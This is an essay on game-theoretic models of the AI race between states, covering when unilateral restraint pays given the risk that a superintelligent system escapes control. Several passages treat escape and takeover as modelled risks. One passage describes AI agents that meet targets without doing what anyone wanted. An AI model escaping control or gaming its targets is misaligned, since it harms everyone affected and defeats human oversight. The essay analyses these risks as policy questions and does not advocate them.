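If the state races, the first system escapes with probability *p*, whoever built it. With probability 1 − *p* the first system works and a second one follows. Assume for now that the two systems fail independently. The second then escapes with probability *p* and causes a catastrophe with probability *rp*. If it doesn't cause one, the state is as likely to have won as to have lost, and the expected gain from winning cancels the expected loss from losing. The expected value of racing is therefore −*pL* − (1 − *p*)*rpL*.

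Subtracting the second payoff from the first shows that restraint is better by

(1 − *p*)(*rpL* − *V*).

So restraint is the better choice against a racing rival when *rpL* exceeds *V*, that is, when the danger that the second system would add outweighs an even chance of winning. The table shows the payoffs at a risk of 20 percent, with *V* = 1 and *L* = 9.

| *r* | State restrains, rival races | Both race |
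|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.5 | −2.60 | −2.52 |
| 1 | −2.60 | −3.24 |

When *r* is 1, the state is better off standing aside, although it is certain to lose the race and its rival's system still has a one-in-five chance of ruining everyone. When *r* is 0.5, racing is slightly better.

The value of *r* makes no difference when the rival restrains, because there is no second system. With *L* at 9*V*, mutual restraint therefore still becomes stable at 10 percent. If *r* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10 percent, an assurance game from 10 to 11.1 percent, and a harmony game above that. The assurance range, in which a state restrains itself only if its rival does, is then only about one percentage point wide, but it widens quickly as *r* falls.

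| *r* | Harmony starts at, if *L* = 9*V* | Harmony starts at, if *L* = 99*V* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 44.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | never | 10.1% |

In the last row of the middle column, the second system is so unlikely to do harm that restraint against a racing rival is not worthwhile at any risk below certainty. But this result again depends on *L*. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good might hold back alone even if the first system would almost certainly contain the second.

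*V* and *r* are not independent. If the winner's system is powerful enough to take over the other country, it can probably also find and shut down a dangerous system there. *V* is then large and *r* is close to 0, which is the worst combination for unilateral caution. If the first system brings only a modest advantage, it may not be able to stop an escaped one, so *V* is small and *r* is high. The lead Aschenbrenner describes, which defeats even a nuclear deterrent, fits a low *r*. Fearing complete domination by the winner is inconsistent with treating the loser's escaped system as unstoppable, unless attack is much easier than defence. For example, an escaped system might be able to release an engineered virus before anyone noticed it.

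How far apart the two states finish also matters. A state that finishes a week after its rival may lose control of its system before the rival's system can intervene, but a state that finishes two years later probably won't be able to release a system at all.

### Dying only once

Economists worked on a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether an airline would pay to check baggage when a bomb could also reach its planes in a bag transferred from another airline. An airline has much less reason to pay if it believes that the others will not, because checking its own bags does no good on a flight destroyed by a transferred one. In the version published in 2003, Kunreuther and Heal found two equilibria for a wide range of costs and risks, one where everybody invests in protection and one where nobody does. Heal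 and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extended the analysis to other disasters that can happen only once and whose risk depends on what others do.

In the formula for AI, the factor (1 − *p*) captures the same effect. The state's own restraint matters only if the rival's system has not already caused a catastrophe. If it has, winning the race would be worthless too. The factor therefore reduces the benefits and disadvantages of restraint by the same proportion and does not affect the threshold.

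This changes if restraint has a cost that the state bears whatever happens, such as tax revenue lost while its companies stand idle. Suppose this cost is 0.5, with *V* = 1, *L* = 9 and *r* = 1. Restraint alone is then worthwhile only if the risk is between about 18 and 93 percent. Above 93 percent, the state expects the rival's system to ruin it anyway, so it has almost no selfish reason to give up the revenue by being careful at home, although it still has strong reason to want the rival to stop.

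### Systems that fail together

Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and found that the chance was small. The LessWrong post mentions this as another possible assurance game, because a high chance would have given every country a reason not to build the bomb as long as the others didn't. It also shows a weakness in the calculation with *r*. Whether a nuclear explosion ignites the air depends on physics that is the same in every country. Once one bomb has gone off without igniting the air, a second bomb of the same kind won't ignite it either, however worried people were beforehand.

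The same may be partly true of AI. Developers in both countries might use similar training methods, so that a method that fails for one fails for the other, or one might steal the other's code. What matters for a state facing a racing rival is the chance that the second system escapes *given that the first did not*. This equals *p* only if the systems fail independently. With a correlation ρ between the failures, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together, it is *p*(1 − ρ). Restraint alone then pays when

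*rp*(1 − ρ)*L* > *V*.

A correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as halving *r*. When *L* is 9*V* and *r* is 1, it raises the point where harmony starts from 11.1 to 22.2 percent. With the same correlation and an *r* of 0.5, harmony starts at 44.4 percent.

Much of the correlation may come from uncertainty about how hard superintelligence is to control. Suppose officials think control is equally likely to be easy, with each system having a 5 percent chance of escaping, or hard, with each having a 95 percent chance. Their overall estimate of *p* is 50 percent, well above the 11.1 percent at which harmony would start if failures were independent. But if the first system stays under control, the problem is very probably easy, and the chance that the second escapes is only 9.5 percent. The second system then adds an expected loss of 0.095 × 9 = 0.855, which is less than the 1 that the state gives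 up by conceding, so these officials should still answer racing with racing even though they put the risk at 50 percent.

So a high estimate of the danger isn't enough by itself to justify unilateral restraint. In this model, someone who thinks AI will kill everyone because alignment is fundamentally unsolved has a weaker reason for unilateral restraint than someone who thinks each project might make its own fatal mistake. Both should be glad to restrain themselves if the rival does.

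The second system may also be riskier than the first, because a state that is about to lose might cut corners to catch up, and knowing that its rival has succeeded might make it overconfident in its own design. If the second system's chance of escape is therefore higher than *p*, the case for standing aside is even stronger.

### When one reckless project is enough

In a model published by the RAND Corporation, which does a lot of research for the US government, a second reckless project adds nothing to the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two countries choose between a "baseline" strategy and an "accelerated" one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Restraint here means choosing the baseline, which is much milder than a pause, because the model assumes that one of the two countries will develop AGI either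 way.

The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. Two countries that follow the same strategy are equally likely to be first. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the careful country has a lower chance, *x*, of being first. If at least one country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and an assurance game if *c* is larger.

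Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 5. The advantage from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, well below *c*. The state's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State careful** | 6 | −1 |
| **State accelerates** | 3 | 1 |

The state should be careful if its rival is. If the rival accelerates, the state does better by 2 if it accelerates too. Raising *c* to 500 turns the right-hand column into −496 and −494, and accelerating is still better by 2. The rival's acceleration already imposes the whole of *c*, so the state's own care avoids none of it and only lowers the chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues state that in all their games, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. They find that mutual care is the only equilibrium if the careful country is more likely to finish first (*x* above 0.5). They consider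 this a reversal of how races usually work.

A second version of the model runs over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, *C* the interim return to each country when both are careful, and *F* the return to a country that accelerates alone. With fixed strategies, mutual care is an equilibrium if

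*a*[(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < (1 − *a*)(*C* − *F*).

This can make mutual care stable even when the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 1 in the example, the left-hand bracket is 1, so the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving per round, mutual care is stable once it earns each country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. Against a rival that accelerates, however, *c* still cancels out. A state could then gain from being careful alone only if careful development earned it more money in the meantime, a benefit unrelated to catastrophe.

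Abraham and colleagues list the fixed *c* among the assumptions that future work might change. Under this assumption, a single accelerating country creates the whole risk. They note that the game would change if two such countries made a catastrophe more likely than one.

Let *c*₁ be the loss when one country accelerates and *c*₂ the loss when both do. Staying careful against an accelerating rival is better than accelerating if *c*₂ − *c*₁ exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *c*₁ at 5 and *c*₂ at 8 in the example, accelerating against an accelerating rival gives −2 and staying careful gives −1. Staying careful was already the best reply to a careful rival, so it is now the dominant strategy. The RAND model becomes a harmony game because the second reckless project adds 3 to the loss and only 2 to the country's prospects.

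If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the result is a game of chicken, in which each country wants to accelerate if the other is careful and be careful if the other accelerates. One country would hold back out of self-interest while the other kept racing. This is a form of unilateral caution, but not the kind its advocates hope for, because each country would prefer that the other be the careful one.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, preemptive strikes and the prospect of AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" each make the rivalry worse. Root then adds cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.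 Cumulative risk could also support unilateral caution if each country's programme adds to the total. But Root claims only that these risks could favour cooperation, which is weaker than claiming that they give one country reason to hold back while its rival does not. The earlier RAND result therefore stands unless the danger added by the second programme outweighs the benefit of a better chance of being first.

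### When the leader sets the risk

Even if a state adds nothing to the danger when it follows, it may be able to reduce the danger by leading. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more capable firm's system is ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, depends only on how far that system is ahead of safety, so the weaker firm's system never adds to it.

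In this model, the leader can gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. While it is ahead, its own system is the only source of danger, so if it advances no faster than safety does, nobody faces any risk until the rival catches up. Only one system matters in the LessWrong model too, but there a state that pauses against a racing rival always does worse, because pausing immediately puts the rival in first place with the same chance of disaster.

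The size of the hazard decides whether the interval is worth having. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. A leader that races instead of keeping pace with safety makes its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard from racing is higher than that, it gains by slowing down for a while against a rival that always races. If both firms slow down, each also suffers less from the other's progress, so the sacrifice is only (1 − *g*)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two amounts divide the game into three regions, using an "effective" hazard that averages over the rising danger of a race. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the regions are:

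| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | racing only; permanent joint pacing fails |
| 0.5 to 1 | either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| above 1 | keeping pace; racing by both is no longer an equilibrium |

The middle region resembles an assurance game. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, where the rival is certain to race, a leader that keeps pace with safety until the rival catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races from the start. Racing is therefore the better choice against such a rival, by a small margin. Above the upper cutoff, the leader has a reason of its own to slow down at least briefly, even though firms in this model count only their own lost profits, not the damage to everyone else.

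The follower's work, by contrast, creates no danger while it is behind, and in the equilibrium where the leader keeps pace, the follower races until it has caught up. If the United States leads and China follows, the argument from own-source risk would apply to the United States immediately but to China only once it had caught up. This is an odd result for anyone hoping that both countries will independently see the danger at home, and it depends heavily on the assumption that a weaker system cannot escape and do damage. Without that assumption, the follower would also have a reason for caution while it is behind.

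### When the damage stays at home

Most models of the AI race, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat catastrophe as ruinous for everyone, whichever side's haste caused it. But an escaped AI might do most of its damage in the country that built it. It might take over the government's computer networks, or the armed forces that had come to rely on it, and leave other countries shaken but independent.

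Suppose again that only the first system matters, and let *k* be the share of *L* that the state suffers if its rival's system is the one that escapes. Standing aside now means that any escape happens abroad, where it costs the state *kL* instead of *L*. Against a racing rival, restraint pays once

*p* > 2*V* / (2*V* + (1 − *k*)*L*).

With *L* at 9*V*, this threshold is 18.2 percent if foreign accidents do the state no harm (*k* = 0), 30.8 percent if they do half as much harm as its own, and 69 percent if they do nine-tenths as much. If they do equal harm, it is 100 percent, as in the LessWrong model. The state's threshold when its rival restrains is 10 percent in all these cases.

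Grace's story of the wooden horses depends on a low *k*, because the soldiers sack only the city that dragged their horse in. In her story of a crowd on thin ice, *k* is high, because one sprinter can break the ice under everybody. People who mainly fear extinction but find the wooden horses persuasive are applying an argument about local harm to a global one.

In Tan's model, too, a loss that only the deploying side bears restores deterrence. Tan proposes creating such a loss by requiring a developer to deposit money, which it forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. In the version where the charge takes effect only if the system fails, a charge of 20 raises the value at which it is worth deploying first from 1.25 to 6.25, with *p* and *I* as before. The charge would have to be 2*L* to make the developer as cautious as someone who counted both sides' losses,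 and Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the loss from a global catastrophe. Damage at home deters a state in the same way, without a deposit or regulator. It deters best when the disaster is national in scale, because the closer a catastrophe comes to killing everyone, the less a state can protect itself by making sure that somebody else causes it.

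## What finishing first is worth

In most of the models so far, a state that holds back against a racing rival is certain to come second, and it loses as much as the winner gains. Both assumptions increase what a state loses by being cautious. But a cautious state might still finish first if it started ahead or got lucky, and coming second might be bearable if the winner can't use its lead to control other countries. How much a state should risk for victory (premise 3) therefore depends partly on its first-mover advantage, meaning how much better off it would be getting the decisive system before its rival rather than after.

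### A race that the careful state can win

Edward Roussel of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and six colleagues allow for both possibilities in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which extends an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and the contest ends when one of them has superintelligence. The model has its own letters, separate from the *p*, *V* and *L* of the earlier calculations:

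- Δ is the capability gap, the leader's advantage in things like computing power, research and economic size. It is 0 between equals.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, in multiples of what a safe win is worth. Both states pay it in full, whoever's system escapes.
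- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability decides who wins.
- *s* is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for a state that raced.

Racing therefore carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance. An earlier survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Given these results, 15 percent is a reasonable number to try, but nobody has measured the actual risk.

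Skipping precautions also makes a state faster. Racing against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to a state's lead, measured on the same scale as the capability gap. A state whose lead is *g* after this adjustment finishes first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*/σ)). With σ at 0.1, two equal states that make the same choice each win half the time. If one of them pauses and the other races, the pausing state is in effect 0.15 behind and wins 18 percent of the time. A leader with a gap of 0.2 can pause against a racing rival and still be 0.05 ahead, which gives it a 62 percent chance of finishing first.

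Those chances make a harmony game possible here, even though only the winner's system is dangerous. In the earlier model with that feature, a state that stood aside let its rival win without reducing the danger, so no loss was large enough to justify standing aside. Here, the pausing state sometimes wins, and when it does, the world gets a safe system instead of one with a 15 percent chance of escaping.

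The table shows what a state gets by pausing when its rival races, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. The first figure in each pair is for racing and the second for pausing.

| State's position | Chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe | Pausing is better once *C* passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42.5% → 18.2% | 15% → 12.3% | 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | 74.9% → 62.2% | 15% → 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 10.1% → 2.9% | 15% → 14.6% | 16.4 |

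When two states are evenly matched, pausing lowers a state's chance of a safe victory by 24.26 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.74 points. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a win is good (24.26/2.74). A leading state gives up about half as much by pausing and removes more than three times as much danger, so pausing alone is worthwhile for it at a far lower ratio. A pause by the lagging state hardly affects the danger.

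The case for caution is much stronger if the rival pauses. A state equal to its rival that races alone raises its chance of a safe win from 50 to 69.5 percent, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent. It should pause if *C* is above 1.6.

In general, if *P* is a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, the state should pause beside a pausing rival when

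*C* > *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − *e*^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

and beside a racing rival when

*C* > *sW*(1 − *P*)(*e*^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

With *s* at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, the right-hand sides are 5.18*W*(1 − *P*) − 1 and 19.73*W*(1 − *P*) − 1. *P* is one half between equals, which gives the 1.6 and 8.9 above.

The earlier numbers can be converted to *C* for comparison. Winning was worth *V* and losing −*V*, so victory was worth 2*V* more than defeat. If the loss from catastrophe, *L*, is 9*V*, catastrophe is 8*V* worse than defeat. That is four times the difference between victory and defeat, so *C* is 4. An equal state should then hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. To hold back whatever the rival does, it would have to put *L* at about 18.7*V*. A state that puts *L* at 99*V* has a *C* of 49 and should hold back alone, even as the laggard.

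### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four "worlds" by which pairs of choices are stable. These are the values of *C* that produce each world when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| World | Stable outcome | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
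| Subversion | leader pauses, laggard races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Trust is an assurance game. When *C* is 4, two equal states get 0.50 each if both pause and −0.18 each if both race, but a state that pauses while the other races gets −0.31. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and between equal states it is always a prisoner's dilemma. With a gap of 0.2 it isn't, because the leader would pause if the laggard did, at any positive cost of catastrophe. But the laggard prefers to race whatever the leader does, and if *C* is below 1.4, the leader's best response is to race too. A stronger and more cautious state can therefore end up racing because the weaker one does.

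In Subversion, the leader is worried enough to pause even though the laggard races. The laggard races because the leader's caution raises the laggard's chance of victory from 12 to 38 percent. Opponents of unilateral caution warn about this outcome, but the leader accepts it because it would do worse by racing.

When one state is ahead, the laggard's caution in Safe Harmony can depend on the leader's. Between 3.6 and 16.4, the leader pauses for its own reasons and the laggard pauses because the leader has, but the laggard would race if the leader did. The two states don't need a treaty, provided the laggard can see what the leader is doing. This is close to Tegmark's sequence, in which countries restrain their own companies before they coordinate, except that only one of the two countries has to be cautious regardless of what the other does.

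A moderate lead helps. Safe Harmony starts at 8.9 between equals but at about 3.1 when the gap is 0.13, where Trust disappears. At larger gaps the starting point rises again because the laggard, with little chance of winning honestly, has more to gain from cutting corners. The gap has no unit, so it is hard to say where the United States and China would fall on this scale. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures the lead in time instead, and in that paper a leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

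### What kind of pause this is

Roussel and colleagues write about a moratorium, but a state that pauses in their model keeps competing and may well finish first. Even if both states pause, one of them ends up with superintelligence that is certain to be safe. Pausing here means building more slowly and carefully. A state that stopped work altogether would have no chance of beating a racing rival, so no value of *C* would be high enough to justify holding back alone. The model therefore supports unilateral safety standards more than a unilateral ban.

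The safety of careful development matters too. If it were just as slow but still carried a 5 percent risk, the cost at which an equal state should hold back alone would rise from 8.9 to 13.8. People who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, even with more time, would put the remaining risk much higher than 5 percent.

Danger and speed are also linked, because the 0.15 that a racing state gains in capability is also its risk of catastrophe. A more reckless race is therefore a faster one. At a risk of 30 percent, an equal state should hold back alone only once *C* passes 21.3, so holding back alone is harder to justify than at 15 percent. If racing carried the 30 percent risk but brought no more speed than before, the threshold would fall to 3.1. Whether a state should hold back alone therefore depends less on how dangerous racing is than on how much speed it gains for each bit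 of extra danger. Similarly, in RAND's model, mutual care is the only equilibrium if care makes a country more likely to finish first.

Greater uncertainty (σ) makes speed matter less. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the pausing state's chance against an equal rival from 18 to 32 percent, and the threshold for holding back alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula somebody always does. Since σ affects only who does, it is better thought of as luck. A government that believes a few unpredictable discoveries will decide the race has less reason to cut corners than one that expects the biggest computing cluster to win.

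The contest also ends when the first system arrives. Roussel and colleagues note that the losing state might keep building and add to the danger, which would probably strengthen the case for caution, as it did in the LessWrong model.

In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay about the model, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they might lose. The group claims to have shown that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but leaves open whether it is now.

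### Whether the winner could dominate

All the thresholds so far assume that the winner takes everything. They fall quickly if it does not. For equal states with σ at 0.1, pausing is better once *C* passes these values:

| *W* | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | any cost | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | any cost | any cost |

At the bottom of the table, coming second is almost as good as coming first, so the state has no reason to run a 15 percent risk to finish first. This holds even if the state doesn't believe that losing control would cause human extinction.

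*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to think that *W* is well below 1. Advocates of racing expect AGI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They tend to assume that a single step in capability would put its owner beyond the reach of everyone one step behind, but progress may be more gradual. If AI systems advance through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a large lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could get one.

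One reason is that military strength still depends on having large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and a lead in software doesn't immediately produce them. Another is that catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, because a follower can train its own system on answers from the leader's. A rival could also steal the leader's model. In 2025, AI companies generally reached level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. And a rival that expected to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

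An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better ones, could turn a small lead into an enormous one before rivals could respond with theft or bombing, which seems to answer most of these objections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage requires a person or government to stay in control of the system, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves. They don't call any of these points conclusive. AI may make theft harder as well as easier, and better algorithms could give the leader a growing advantage even if extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

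The analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the stakes of the whole competition depend on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. If it doesn't, even a much stronger country will have to be careful with a nuclear-armed adversary. The political scientist James Fearon expects deterrence to hold because, he argues in his contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues instead that a country with a large enough lead might be able to disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation. Aschenbrenner's points about hidden submarines and drone swarms support this view.

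Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's view that countermeasures could keep a nuclear arsenal from being found and destroyed, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But they don't think anyone can settle the question in advance, and they compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack in a crisis. A government acts on its own estimate of *W*, so a mistaken belief in total victory is enough to start a race.

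Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their argument as a set of payoffs. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters. As they add their objections to racing, the columns show how a state's payoffs change.

| Outcome for the state | As advocates of racing see it | Counting the dangers of a race | Also doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
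| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas. In the last column, a state gains nothing by racing alone, so racing is no longer dominant, but it is still the better choice if the rival races (1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless of what the state does. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because a state that refrains makes its rival less likely to race.

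They lower only the payoff for racing alone and leave the loser's at 0. But if the winner probably can't dominate the loser, that makes losing less terrible as well as winning less valuable. If the loser's payoff were raised above 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did. They also mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's victory, which is another reason to change the numbers. Their doubts about the value of winning therefore support unilateral caution better than their table does.

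These papers are not independent, so their agreement doesn't show that strategists in general have come to accept this view. Leonard Dung is an author of three of them, including the one with the KU Leuven model, and two of his co-authors on that paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads.

### When the size of the prize raises the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant advocates of racing that the winner could dominate. They also grant that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that a prize this large can't come without large dangers, so a state can't assess the value of winning separately from the risk of racing.

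One argument is that superintelligence can be decisive only if military capability jumps very quickly, because rivals would see a gradual improvement coming and either keep up or intervene. But people are most likely to lose control of AI during a sudden jump. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on far stronger ones, and nobody would have time to invent new ones. The jump also makes losing control worse, because a system that can overwhelm the world's armed forces can also overwhelm the country that built it.

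A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent might also strike data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited, or it might steal the system instead. The leader may lose its lead if it doesn't prevent theft, but preventing theft may provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out of this dilemma. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is little reason to race against it. The leader might keep the project secret, which seems unlikely for something that needs vast data centres. Or the rival might believe that it can win, but then the race is too close to leave any time for safety.

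Finishing first might disappoint a democracy even if the AI stays under control. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or a few security officials, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use that advantage to stage a coup. A government racing to protect its constitution has to count this risk against the value of winning.

A larger prize usually gives a state less reason to hold back, but it can give more if it also raises the risk. In the KU Leuven model, an equal state with *W* at 0.7 and a 15 percent risk should hold back alone once *C* passes 5.9. If raising *W* to 1 also doubles the risk, without making racing any faster, the threshold drops to 3.1.

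Katzke and Futerman conclude only that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Their case rests on the danger a race poses to both countries, and much of that danger would remain if only one stopped, so it supports cooperation more than stopping first.

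### Defeat compared with extinction

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a state that cares above all about survival would build superintelligence. American officials think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of the superintelligence they are about to build. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will. They regard Chinese domination as just as bad as losing control, so building is the safer choice.

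This depends entirely on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Keeping the same probabilities as before, suppose that a Chinese system would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping, and let losing control be *m* times as bad as Chinese domination. The expected harm to the United States is then 0.1*m* if it builds and 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1*m*) if it holds back. These are equal when *m* is 2.25, so officials who think losing control is three times as bad as Chinese domination should hold back.

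People have disagreed since the first atomic bomb about whether losing to an enemy is worse than risking human extinction. Katzke and Futerman describe as extreme the position of the physicist Arthur Compton, who said, when discussing the fear that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, cite a Cold War slogan that expresses the opposite attitude, "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who think this way could accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

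In the KU Leuven model, a state that regards catastrophe and total defeat as equally bad has a *C* of 0. It will race against an equal rival even if the rival pauses. Evidence would change its decision only by showing that racing carried a risk of catastrophe well above 15 percent, or that losing would be less than total. So a government's view of its enemy can matter as much as its view of the technology. Officials who expect defeat to bring occupation and dictatorship will accept risks that officials who expect a few decades of economic and diplomatic inferiority would reject.

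Total defeat is probably an exaggeration for most pairs of rivals, but a government might understandably plan for it because officials today can't know how a foreign leader would use superintelligence in twenty years.

### Relative power

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that great powers care more about being ahead of a rival than about being safe. It models a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, so a country always loses by pausing alone. If alignment work slows capability growth, each country will do as little of it as it can manage, and both will end up with less safety than would be best for the world.

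To add the missing harm from a runaway system to the formula, let each extra unit of capability increase the country's expected loss from its own systems by *h*. Each unit then adds 1 − *h* to the country's security, so restraint makes the country safer when *h* is above 1. The rivalry weight ψ does not appear in this condition because pausing doesn't change the rival's capability. A country that cares intensely about its rival's strength has more reason to want the rival to stop, but in this formula it has no more reason to keep developing its own AI.

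Relative power matters more in a contest that somebody wins, because a country's own progress then directly lowers its rival's chances. The KU Leuven model with *W* at 1 describes such a contest and can serve as a fairer version of the objection. Being ahead is then worth everything short of avoiding a catastrophe, but a state equal to its rival still holds back alone if *C* is above 8.9. A state that cares about relative power therefore gives up more by being cautious, but may still choose caution.

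*Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves out the harm from losing control because it comes later than defeat, and a government that thinks mostly about the next few years will give it less weight. If the government counts only a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe, it won't hold back alone until the full harm is 44 times the value of winning. This is a realistic account of how governments treat ordinary improvements in AI. It fits superintelligence less well because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a system that can defeat a rival's armed forces this year can also escape its owner this year.

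The same paper also gives reason to doubt that more capability always means more power. The economists describe companies that deploy AI agents faster than people can check their work. Output appears to rise, but some of it meets the targets without doing what anyone wanted, and hidden risks build up. Below a critical level of alignment, each additional agent uses more resources than it contributes in verified work. A country in that condition loses strength as it adds agents, and it could gain relative power by slowing down until it could check what its systems were doing.

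## What a state believes about its rival

Aschenbrenner's case for racing combines four beliefs about China: that it will race, that it may be close behind, that its system will work, and that its victory would be intolerable. Any of these can be true without the others, though policy debates tend to merge them into a single belief that China is a threat. A rival may be racing but years behind, or close behind but uninterested in superintelligence, and its system may work but leave other countries much as they were. Premise 4, that the rival's conduct does not reverse the verdict, depends on all four beliefs, and each affects the case for restraint differently.

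### How likely the rival must be to hold back

Take the first belief on its own, and let *q* be the chance that the rival restrains itself, which here means not building superintelligence. In the extended LessWrong model, restraint is better than racing by *pL* − (1 − *p*)*V* if the rival restrains itself too. If the rival races, restraint is better by (1 − *p*)(*rpL* − *V*), where *r* is the chance that an escaped system which arrives second still causes a catastrophe. A state that doesn't know which rival it faces should weight the two by their probabilities and hold back if

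*q*[*pL* − (1 − *p*)*V*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)(*rpL* − *V*) ≥ 0.

The table shows how large *q* must be when *L* is 9*V*. "Any" means the state should hold back even if the rival is certain to race.

| Risk of escape, *p* | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 53% | any |
| 20% | 44% | 31% | any |
| 30% | 26% | 10% | any |
| 50% | 11% | any | any |
| 90% | 1.2% | any | any |

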